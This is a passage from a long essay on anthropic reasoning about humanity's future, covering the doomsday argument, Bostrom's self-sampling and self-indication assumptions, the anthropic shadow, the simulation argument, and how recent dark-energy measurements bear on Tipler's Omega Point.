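Carter's formula predicts how long the Earth will stay habitable. The doomsday argument predicts how long humanity will last, by applying self-selection directly to humanity and counting births. In *Doomsday Revisited*, Carter (2022) recalls first presenting the argument at a meeting that Martin Rees organized in Cambridge about 40 years earlier. He did not publish it, and it is not in his 1983 paper, although in the discussion printed with that paper he remarks that one might apply the anthropic principle to a man-made ecological disaster.

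The doomsday argument is not in the 1986 book either. Section 8.7 makes no use of our place in the order of births, and the index has no entry for doomsday. According to *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a guide to the literature by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, Leslie was the first to discuss the argument in print, in 1989. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) lists Leslie's article as "Risking the world's end", in the *Bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society*. Carter originated both the doomsday argument and the book's formula, but neither was derived from the other.

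Leslie reasons about people as you might reason about numbered balls in an urn. Suppose the urn contains either ten balls or a thousand, and you draw number seven. You should now think it much more likely that there are only ten, because your chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if there were ten balls and one in a thousand if there were a thousand.

Say you start out 5% confident that there will only ever be 200 billion humans, and 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so your own birth rank is near that number. If you are a random draw from all humans, your chance of having exactly that rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable on the first:

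(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.95 × 1) ≈ 53

The odds are now about 53 to 1 in favour of the smaller total, so your confidence in it should rise from 5% to about 98%. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would be born within 800 years.

The result depends on how likely you thought the smaller total was at first. If you began with 0.1% confidence in it, you would end at about 50%, and with 0.01% at about 9%. So the argument does not make efforts to prevent extinction pointless, because anything that lowers the initial probability of an early end also lowers the corrected probability.

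The astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in *Nature* in 1993. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) distinguishes this "delta-t argument" from Leslie's. Gott assumes only that we observe something at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that this moment falls in the middle 95% of its duration, so its future should last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means about 5,000 to 8 million more years.

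Gott's version needs no prior estimate of the risks, but it leaves out what we already know. It would give a healthy one-year-old an even chance of dying within a year. Leslie's version is better in this respect because it adjusts an estimate already based on other evidence.

Carter now draws a milder conclusion. He had first assumed that the population always doubled at about the same rate, which would make the number of people who had ever lived similar to the number alive. The argument then predicted a drastic fall in population within a few generations. But United Nations estimates showed that earlier doublings had taken much longer, so about ten times as many people had lived as were alive. Carter therefore expects roughly 100 billion future births, which could all happen soon or be spread over a very long time in a much smaller population. He finds this somewhat reassuring about a catastrophe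 in our lifetimes, but it rules out keeping a large population for ever.

### Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption

The doomsday argument treats you as a randomly selected human, although no random selection took place. Bostrom calls the underlying principle the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). It is roughly the rule that you should reason as if you were a random observer from a suitable reference class.

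One of his thought experiments makes the rule seem hard to reject. A dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are one of the prisoners and cannot see the outside of your cell. It seems you should be 90% confident that it is blue, because if every prisoner bet on blue, 90% of them would win.

Bostrom also thinks that cosmology needs something like SSA. In a large enough universe, somebody will make almost any given observation, if only through a freak accident or a hallucination. Knowing that somebody observes what we do therefore cannot help us choose between theories of such a universe. We have to compare the proportion of observers who would make our observations under each theory. Carter's weak principle requires us to allow for selection effects but does not specify how.

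However, SSA also leads to some strange conclusions. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve as the first two humans, who resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If they have a child, they will have billions of descendants. SSA treats it as extremely improbable that they would be the first two of billions of humans, so Adam can be nearly certain that a deer will appear without his having to hunt.

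Part of the difficulty is deciding whether the reference class should include intelligent machines that replace us. If it does, the doomsday argument is evidence against the vast machine populations that Moravec expects. If it doesn't, an early end to humanity might only mean that our descendants are no longer human. Bostrom proposes applying SSA to moments of an observer's life instead of whole lives, and allowing the reference class to differ from one moment to another. We then don't have to place ourselves in the same class as people or machines in the far future, as the doomsday argument requires. He considers the argument "inconclusive", but also rejects most of the popular refutations.

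This verdict is reasonable, but if we can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by choosing a different reference class, SSA will do little to correct our biases unless we have an independent reason for our choice. Bostrom accepts that the choice may be partly subjective.

Bostrom complains that Barrow and Tipler added to the confusion by coining new "anthropic principles", some of which have little to do with selection effects. He counted more than thirty such principles in the literature, and he calls the FAP "pure speculation". He also objects that their WAP refers only to carbon-based life, whereas Carter meant his own version to apply to any observer.

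Barrow and Tipler partly answer this on page 557, where they say that other kinds of intelligent being may exist but that our own observations are still subject to the conditions that produced us. This is enough to explain the age of the universe, but not to reason about the future, where the question is whether we should count ourselves among other kinds of observer. It is odd that a book that expects machines to succeed us defines its main principle in a way that excludes them. Bostrom is less fair when he accuses Barrow and Tipler of calling the WAP a tautology, a mistake Gardner also made.

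### The anthropic shadow

Selection effects can also distort our estimates of particular dangers. Ćirković, who had written about the FAP with Bostrom, examined this problem for natural disasters with him and Anders Sandberg in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). We use the traces of past asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions to estimate how often such disasters happen. But if one had wiped out our ancestors, we would not be here to find its traces, so our records may make the world look safer than it is.

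Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes a planet with probability P during some period, and that if it does, observers still evolve with probability Q. The proportion of observers who find such a disaster in their past is then:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Observers who estimated the danger directly from their own planet's past would greatly underestimate it. The effect is largest for the most destructive disasters, and for recent ones, which would have left little time to recover. Some evidence avoids this bias. For example, an asteroid that hit the Moon would not have killed our ancestors, so we can use lunar craters to check how often large impacts happen.

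The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this does not bias the historical record. The disagreement is largely about whether our survival is itself evidence. For example, a disaster that nobody could survive might have had a probability of either 50% or 1%. If you take your survival for granted, the absence of past disasters is not evidence either way, since you were certain to find none. If you instead count your survival as evidence, it favours the lower probability, because you had a 99% chance of surviving if the risk was 1% but only a 50% chance if it was 50%, and this is the same conclusion you would reach by taking the record at face value.

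Thomas's conclusion is hard to reject if there is only one inhabited planet. If there are very many, some observers would exist on either theory, so it is less clear that our existence favours the safer one. It does if you accept the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers. The anthropic shadow is therefore a less straightforward correction than the one in the mousetrap case, and a forecaster should not simply scale up a risk estimate because of it.

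### Simulated universes and Barrow's response

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom combined reasoning about random observers with the idea that a mind could run on a computer. An advanced civilization would have enough computing power to simulate vast numbers of people like its own ancestors. Even if few civilizations did this, simulated people could greatly outnumber the rest. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things is true:

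- Almost no civilizations at our stage survive to become capable of such simulations.
- Almost none of those that do are interested in running them.
- Almost everyone with experiences like ours is living in a simulation.

The argument does not establish which of the three is true. It also depends on the assumption that a simulated person would be conscious, a question Barrow and Tipler had set aside.

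Barrow took up the argument in a short undated essay, *Living in a Simulated Universe*, whose latest references are from 2003 and 2004. The essay cites Bostrom's paper, so here influence clearly ran back to Barrow. He had already written about simulated minds, and he cites his own book *Pi in the Sky* (1992) for the claim that advanced civilizations could simulate universes with conscious inhabitants. He took from Bostrom the step of comparing the numbers of simulated and real observers. But he reports only the conclusion that we are more likely to be simulated than real, and omits Bostrom's other two possibilities.

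Barrow calls that conclusion "alarming" and asks how we could tell whether it was true. He expects simulators to take shortcuts, as film animators do when they draw light on a lake without calculating the physics. Their knowledge of the laws of nature would probably be incomplete, so small errors would build up until someone had to correct them. The inhabitants might therefore notice sudden glitches, or slow changes in the constants of nature. Barrow cites a 2001 paper he wrote with the astronomer John Webb and others, which reported evidence that one constant had varied over cosmic history. He repeated the prediction in *The infinite book* (2005).

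This is not a very strong test. Constants might also change in an unsimulated universe, and physicists had long before proposed theories in which they do. The absence of glitches would not show that we are real either, because simulators could edit the memories of anyone who noticed an error, or go back a few seconds and run the simulation again, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2003.

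## Where the two views part: whether thought can go on for ever, and whether a vast future is improbable

Carter's lesson about bias does not by itself rule out an endless future. Whether thought can go on for ever depends first on physics, and astronomers have learned a lot since 1986 about how the universe is likely to end. But even a future that physics permits may be improbable, if our early place in the order of births is evidence against it. Astronomical observations will not settle this second dispute, which is about how to reason.

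### The cosmological constant

In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler calculated that a civilization could process infinitely many bits in a universe that expands for ever, as well as in one that collapses (pp. 663–670). As space cools, processing each bit takes less energy, so a finite supply of energy can last for ever if the civilization uses it slowly enough. They suggested storing memory in positronium, in which an electron and its antiparticle orbit each other. Parallel spins could represent 1 and opposite spins 0.

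They make one clear exception on page 668, where they write that if the cosmological constant is positive, an ever-expanding universe ends up growing exponentially and information processing dies out. Matter thins out as space grows, but the energy of the cosmological constant keeps the same density, so it eventually dominates. Every civilization is then surrounded by a horizon, and nothing from beyond it can ever reach them. The horizon also gives off faint radiation, at about 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, so the minimum energy needed to process a bit stops falling. With a finite stock of energy and a fixed minimum per bit, a civilization can process only a finite number of bits.

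In early 1998, two teams announced that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from us, driven by some unknown repulsion (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The simplest explanation was a positive cosmological constant.

The following year Ćirković and Bostrom, in *Cosmological Constant and the Final Anthropic Hypothesis*, worked out what this meant for the FAP. They dropped the claim that intelligence must arise and any suggestion of purpose, but kept the claim that intelligence, once it exists, will never die out. This could mean that at least one civilization lasts for ever, or only that new civilizations always replace the old ones. They adopted the stronger meaning because it bears on whether our own descendants could survive. They concluded that a positive cosmological constant refutes the hypothesis for a single universe.

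The remaining hope was that a civilization might escape to a younger region, perhaps through a wormhole. In the physicist Andrei Linde's theory of chaotic inflation, our universe is one of a vast number of regions, and new ones keep forming. Ćirković and Bostrom require a universe to give its inhabitants enough time to evolve and develop the technology to escape before exponential expansion takes over. By their estimate, this expansion took over in our universe two to four billion years ago, so we have already missed the deadline. The much later time when usable energy runs out would be a more sensible deadline.

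Escape also revives the question that Barrow and Tipler asked about the Galaxy. If civilizations can move between universes, and some universes are far older than ours, their inhabitants should have reached us by now. Ćirković and Bostrom admit that this makes the hypothesis less probable, but suggest that new universes may form faster than anyone can colonize them. This condition is too weak as stated. If universes were colonized half as fast as new ones formed, half of all universes would eventually be colonies. The colonized share would have to stay very small to explain why nobody has come.

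A civilization might instead send only information. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* describes a 2000 paper by Jaume Garriga, Ken Olum and others, who found formidable obstacles to this but could not rule out an infinite number of civilized regions.

### Universes that would work

Barrow and Hervik asked in 2003 which ever-expanding universes would allow endless information processing if the cosmological constant were zero. Their machines run on differences in expansion, which can be arbitrarily small because gravitational waves sustain them. The machines can also become steadily less efficient, if they do so slowly enough. In the limiting case, the total number of bits processed grows only as the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the universe's age adds the same number of bits. The total grows very slowly but without limit.

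But space must be infinite. In the main type of universe they studied, a finite space would have to expand equally in all directions, which would remove the temperature differences. The universe must also expand faster than a flat one, which has just enough matter to keep slowing down without ever stopping. In their 1986 book, Barrow and Tipler made a "very tentative prediction" that the universe was flat or closed, because too little positronium would form in one that expanded faster. Barrow's later result therefore favours the type of universe they had thought least suitable. Tipler needs nearly the opposite, a finite universe that collapses.

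### How Tipler's predictions fared

Tipler made several numerical predictions in 1994 that experiments have since tested, including one for the universe's expansion rate, the Hubble constant. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) gives a value of 68.8 ± 0.6 kilometres per second per megaparsec, assuming the standard cosmological model. Measurements based on nearby stars and supernovae tend to give about 73.

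| Quantity | Tipler's prediction | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Top quark mass | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Higgs boson mass | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant | at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | about 69–73 km/s per megaparsec |

Tipler correctly predicted the mass of the top quark, which physicists discovered in 1995, but this success was not very surprising. By his own account, experiments had already narrowed the mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV, and his prediction covered roughly 40% of that range. His prediction for the mass of the Higgs boson was off by almost five times his stated margin of error.

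Tipler had an unusual reason for predicting that the Higgs boson would be as heavy as theory allowed. In his theory, heat will eventually destroy all molecules as the universe collapses, so life must first move its memory into waves that fill all of space. He thought life could use the Higgs field to slow the collapse during the transfer, and that this would be most likely to succeed if the boson had the maximum mass. The failure of his prediction counts against the assumption that physics is as favourable to life as possible, but not against collapse itself. The Hubble constant is a bigger problem, because Tipler said his theory required the limit he gave for it.

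In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler accepts that if the expansion of the universe kept accelerating for ever, life would die out and his theory would be false. But he argues that our descendants will stop the acceleration. In his account, the Higgs field acts like an enormous negative cosmological constant, and a positive one almost cancels it. The cancellation is imperfect because there is more matter than antimatter, which keeps the Higgs field slightly above its lowest energy. Fusing hydrogen releases only 0.7% of its mass as energy, so he expects advanced civilizations to want to convert all of matter's mass into energy. As they use up the matter, the Higgs field will sink to its lowest energy, the acceleration will stop and the universe will collapse.

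But the acceleration has to stop everywhere, and our descendants could never travel beyond about ten billion light years. Tipler concludes that there must be other intelligent species, roughly one in each region of that size, all burning matter in the same way. He infers this from his belief that the laws of physics require a collapse, because otherwise black holes would evaporate completely and destroy information, which quantum mechanics forbids. He reports Martin Rees's objection that many physicists do not accept this argument.

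The mechanism is doubtful too. Physicists generally think the Higgs field in empty space has already settled, however much matter there is elsewhere. Nobody knows how to convert matter as Tipler proposes, either. He did suggest a test. If he is right, the radiation left over from the Big Bang should pass through poor conductors more easily than ordinary heat radiation of the same temperature.

### Whether dark energy is fading

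The acceleration might also end naturally, because the dark energy that drives it may change over time, unlike a cosmological constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic distance between galaxies, which astronomers can use as a ruler to trace how fast space has expanded. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, explains that the first three years of data, presented in March 2025, suggest that the acceleration is weakening.

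Physicists measure such evidence in sigmas. If dark energy were constant, a three-sigma result would occur by chance about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want five sigma before claiming a discovery. According to *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026), DESI's data gave 3.1 sigma when combined with the Big Bang's leftover radiation. Adding supernovae gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. Astronomers have since recalibrated the supernovae behind the highest figure, which lowers it to 3.2, according to *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026).

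Much of the evidence that dark energy is changing depends on comparing the early universe with the recent one. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) found a difference of only about 1.6 sigma from a cosmological constant using DESI and supernovae, and about 3 sigma when radiation left over from the early universe was included. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), which used only data from the more recent universe, reports 2.3 sigma. However, a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also suggests that dark energy is changing, according to Lea (2026) in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*.

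Specialists disagree about how to interpret this. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced", while the Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. The evidence is good enough to reopen the question of how the universe ends, but does not settle it.

Even if dark energy is fading, nobody knows where it will stop. If it levels off at a smaller positive value, endless processing remains impossible. If it becomes negative, it will pull space together and the universe will collapse. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, fitted one model to the data and found a 93.8% preference for a future in which dark energy becomes negative. *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025) uses another model and predicts a collapse when the universe is about 33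 billion years old, some 19 billion years from now.

These forecasts are only as good as the models. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) points out that DESI measures distances and expansion rates, and that physicists need further assumptions to infer anything about dark energy from them. A small difference in a model can also reverse its forecast. In one example from *Crunching, Bouncing, and Cyclical Cosmologies from Dark Sector Interactions* (2026), dark energy turns into dark matter, and the universe expands for ever if the interaction strength is 0.724 but collapses if it is 0.728.

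### Why collapse would not be enough

A collapse would not establish an Omega Point, because Tipler needs a finite universe that life can fill, and negative dark energy can make even an infinite one collapse. He expected the collapse to begin about 10¹⁸ years from now, which would give life plenty of time to fill the universe, but nineteen billion years would be far too short. Space is so close to flat that, if it is finite and has the simplest closed shape, its far side must be more than 400 billion light years away. Even light could cover only a fraction of that distance before the end.

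Life would also have to steer the collapse so that light could circle the universe infinitely many times in every direction. Tipler estimates that each trip requires the universe to shrink by a factor of about 70 in one direction while staying roughly the same size in the others.

A universe that starts its collapse a billion billion light years across, and shrinks in every direction by a factor of 70 each round, will reach the Planck length in fewer than 40 rounds. Quantum gravity should become important at that length, and nobody knows whether the process could continue below it.

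Convincing evidence that dark energy is truly constant would therefore rule out endless thought in our universe. Even convincing evidence of a coming collapse would not show that thought can go on for ever, because the other requirements would still have to be met, and physicists could not check the last of these without a theory of quantum gravity.

### How the Self-Indication Assumption cancels doomsday

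Even if an endless future is impossible, ours could be vastly longer than our past. The doomsday argument counts against that too. In Leslie's version, someone starts out 5% confident that there will only ever be 200 billion humans and 95% confident that there will be 200 trillion. After taking their birth rank into account, they become 98% confident of the smaller total.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds a step. If your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to their number, it favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1:

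- The initial odds of the smaller total against the larger are 5 : 95.
- Your existence changes them to 5 : 95,000, so your confidence in the smaller total falls to about 0.005%.
- Your birth rank is 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total, which changes the odds to 5,000 : 95,000.
- This is the same as 5 : 95, so your confidence returns to 5%.

The result does not depend on the numbers chosen, because both adjustments equal the ratio of the two totals. The philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks made essentially this reply in 1992.

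Bostrom objects that SIA favours theories with many observers too strongly. In *Anthropic Bias* he imagines that physicists have narrowed the choice to two theories. The first implies a universe with a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother. The philosopher says that our existence already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. If the experiment then favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour the second by a million to one.

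Birth rank does not cancel the bonus here. The additional people in the doomsday argument are all born after us, so we know we are not among them. The additional observers in the larger universe may be on other planets at the same stage of history as ours, and for all we know, we are among them.

Olum defended SIA in *The Doomsday Argument and the Number of Possible Observers* (2002), arguing that we should treat possible observers the same way as actual ones. If a universe contains both short-lived and long-lived civilizations, most people live in the long-lived ones, and someone who discovers that they were born early has no special reason to expect an early end. Olum thought the same should hold if only one kind of civilization exists and we do not know which.

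He supported this with an argument from quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes of a quantum event occur, but on other interpretations only one does. If we treated possible and actual observers differently, our predictions would depend on which interpretation is true, even though the interpretations give the same predictions for every ordinary experiment.

Bostrom and Ćirković replied in 2003 that this defence does not overcome the presumptuous philosopher objection. They added that we can reject SIA without accepting the doomsday argument if we let the reference class vary, as Bostrom had proposed.

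A defender of SIA might answer the presumptuous philosopher objection by giving theories a lower initial probability the more observers they imply. But if a penalty large enough to answer the objection also applied to future people, it would bring back the doomsday argument.

### More recent work

The presumptuous philosopher thought experiment supports the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) less than it may seem to, because SSA can lead to equally presumptuous conclusions. Under SSA, the larger the future we consider, the more strongly our birth rank counts against it, so a big enough future would remain improbable whatever engineers discovered about our prospects. Joe Carlsmith made a similar point in his 2021 essay series *SIA > SSA*. He is uncomfortable with what the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) implies about the two theories but prefers it to what SSA implies.

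In *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), Teruji Thomas instead starts from the principle that our confidence in an event should usually match its known chance, and develops a version of it that blocks the doomsday argument. His version is appealing in the case of Adam and the deer, where we know roughly how often wounded deer walk past caves. It is less clear how it helps when we are unsure of the chances, as we are with human extinction.

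Olum later examined a weaker form of the argument, with Austin Gerig and Alexander Vilenkin, in *Universal Doomsday* (2013). They assume that the universe contains many civilizations and ask what proportion of them last. Suppose long-lived civilizations have 1,000 times as many members as short-lived ones, and every proportion is equally likely at first. Our early birth rank then lowers our chance of being in a long-lived civilization from 50% to about 14%, whereas the traditional argument would lower it to 0.1%. The difference arises because our civilization could easily be long-lived even in a universe where such civilizations are quite rare. SIA would restore the chance to 50%.

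SIA also has a gloomy consequence. It favours theories on which many civilizations reach our stage, as Katja Grace pointed out in a 2010 thesis. Suppose civilizations like ours arise either in one galaxy in a thousand and usually spread, or in every galaxy and almost never spread. Either could explain why we see no visitors, but SIA favours the second by 1,000 to 1. Barrow and Tipler inferred from the absence of probes that we are probably alone. Someone who accepts SIA should worry instead that civilizations like ours are common and that something usually stops them from spreading.

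### Machine minds and infinite numbers

The dispute matters most for the future that Moravec and Kurzweil expect. Suppose there will be 200 billion humans and either no machine minds or 10¹⁸ of them. If machines belong in our reference class, our chance of being human in the second case is only one in five million, so our being human would be overwhelming evidence against a machine future. If machines do not belong in it, our being human is no evidence either way. With SIA, it makes no difference whether we include the machines, because including them increases the bonus and reduces our chance of being human by the same factor.

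The doomsday argument also conflicts with the FAP less than one might expect. The FAP requires endless information processing, but the doomsday argument depends on the number of observers. If the machines that succeed us were not conscious, they could process information for ever after the last observer had died. A single immortal mind would also satisfy the FAP while adding only one observer. The conflict returns if we count moments of experience instead, as Bostrom suggests, because that mind would have infinitely many.

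Neither assumption works well with infinitely many observers. If births never end, SSA gives each person a zero chance of having their particular birth rank, so everyone in an endless series would wrongly conclude that the series must end. SIA errs in the opposite direction by giving an infinite bonus to any theory with infinitely many observers, so we would be certain of such a theory before looking at any evidence. Multiplying the infinite bonus by the zero chance of our birth rank gives no definite answer.

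We cannot simply use proportions either, because in an infinite population they depend on the order in which we list its members. If we alternate humans and machines, half of the list is human. If we list nine machines for every human, a tenth of it is, although both lists contain the same individuals. Cosmologists call this the measure problem, and they have not agreed on a solution. Without one, we can use anthropic reasoning to argue for or against a vast finite future, but not to assign a probability to the endless one that Tipler predicted.
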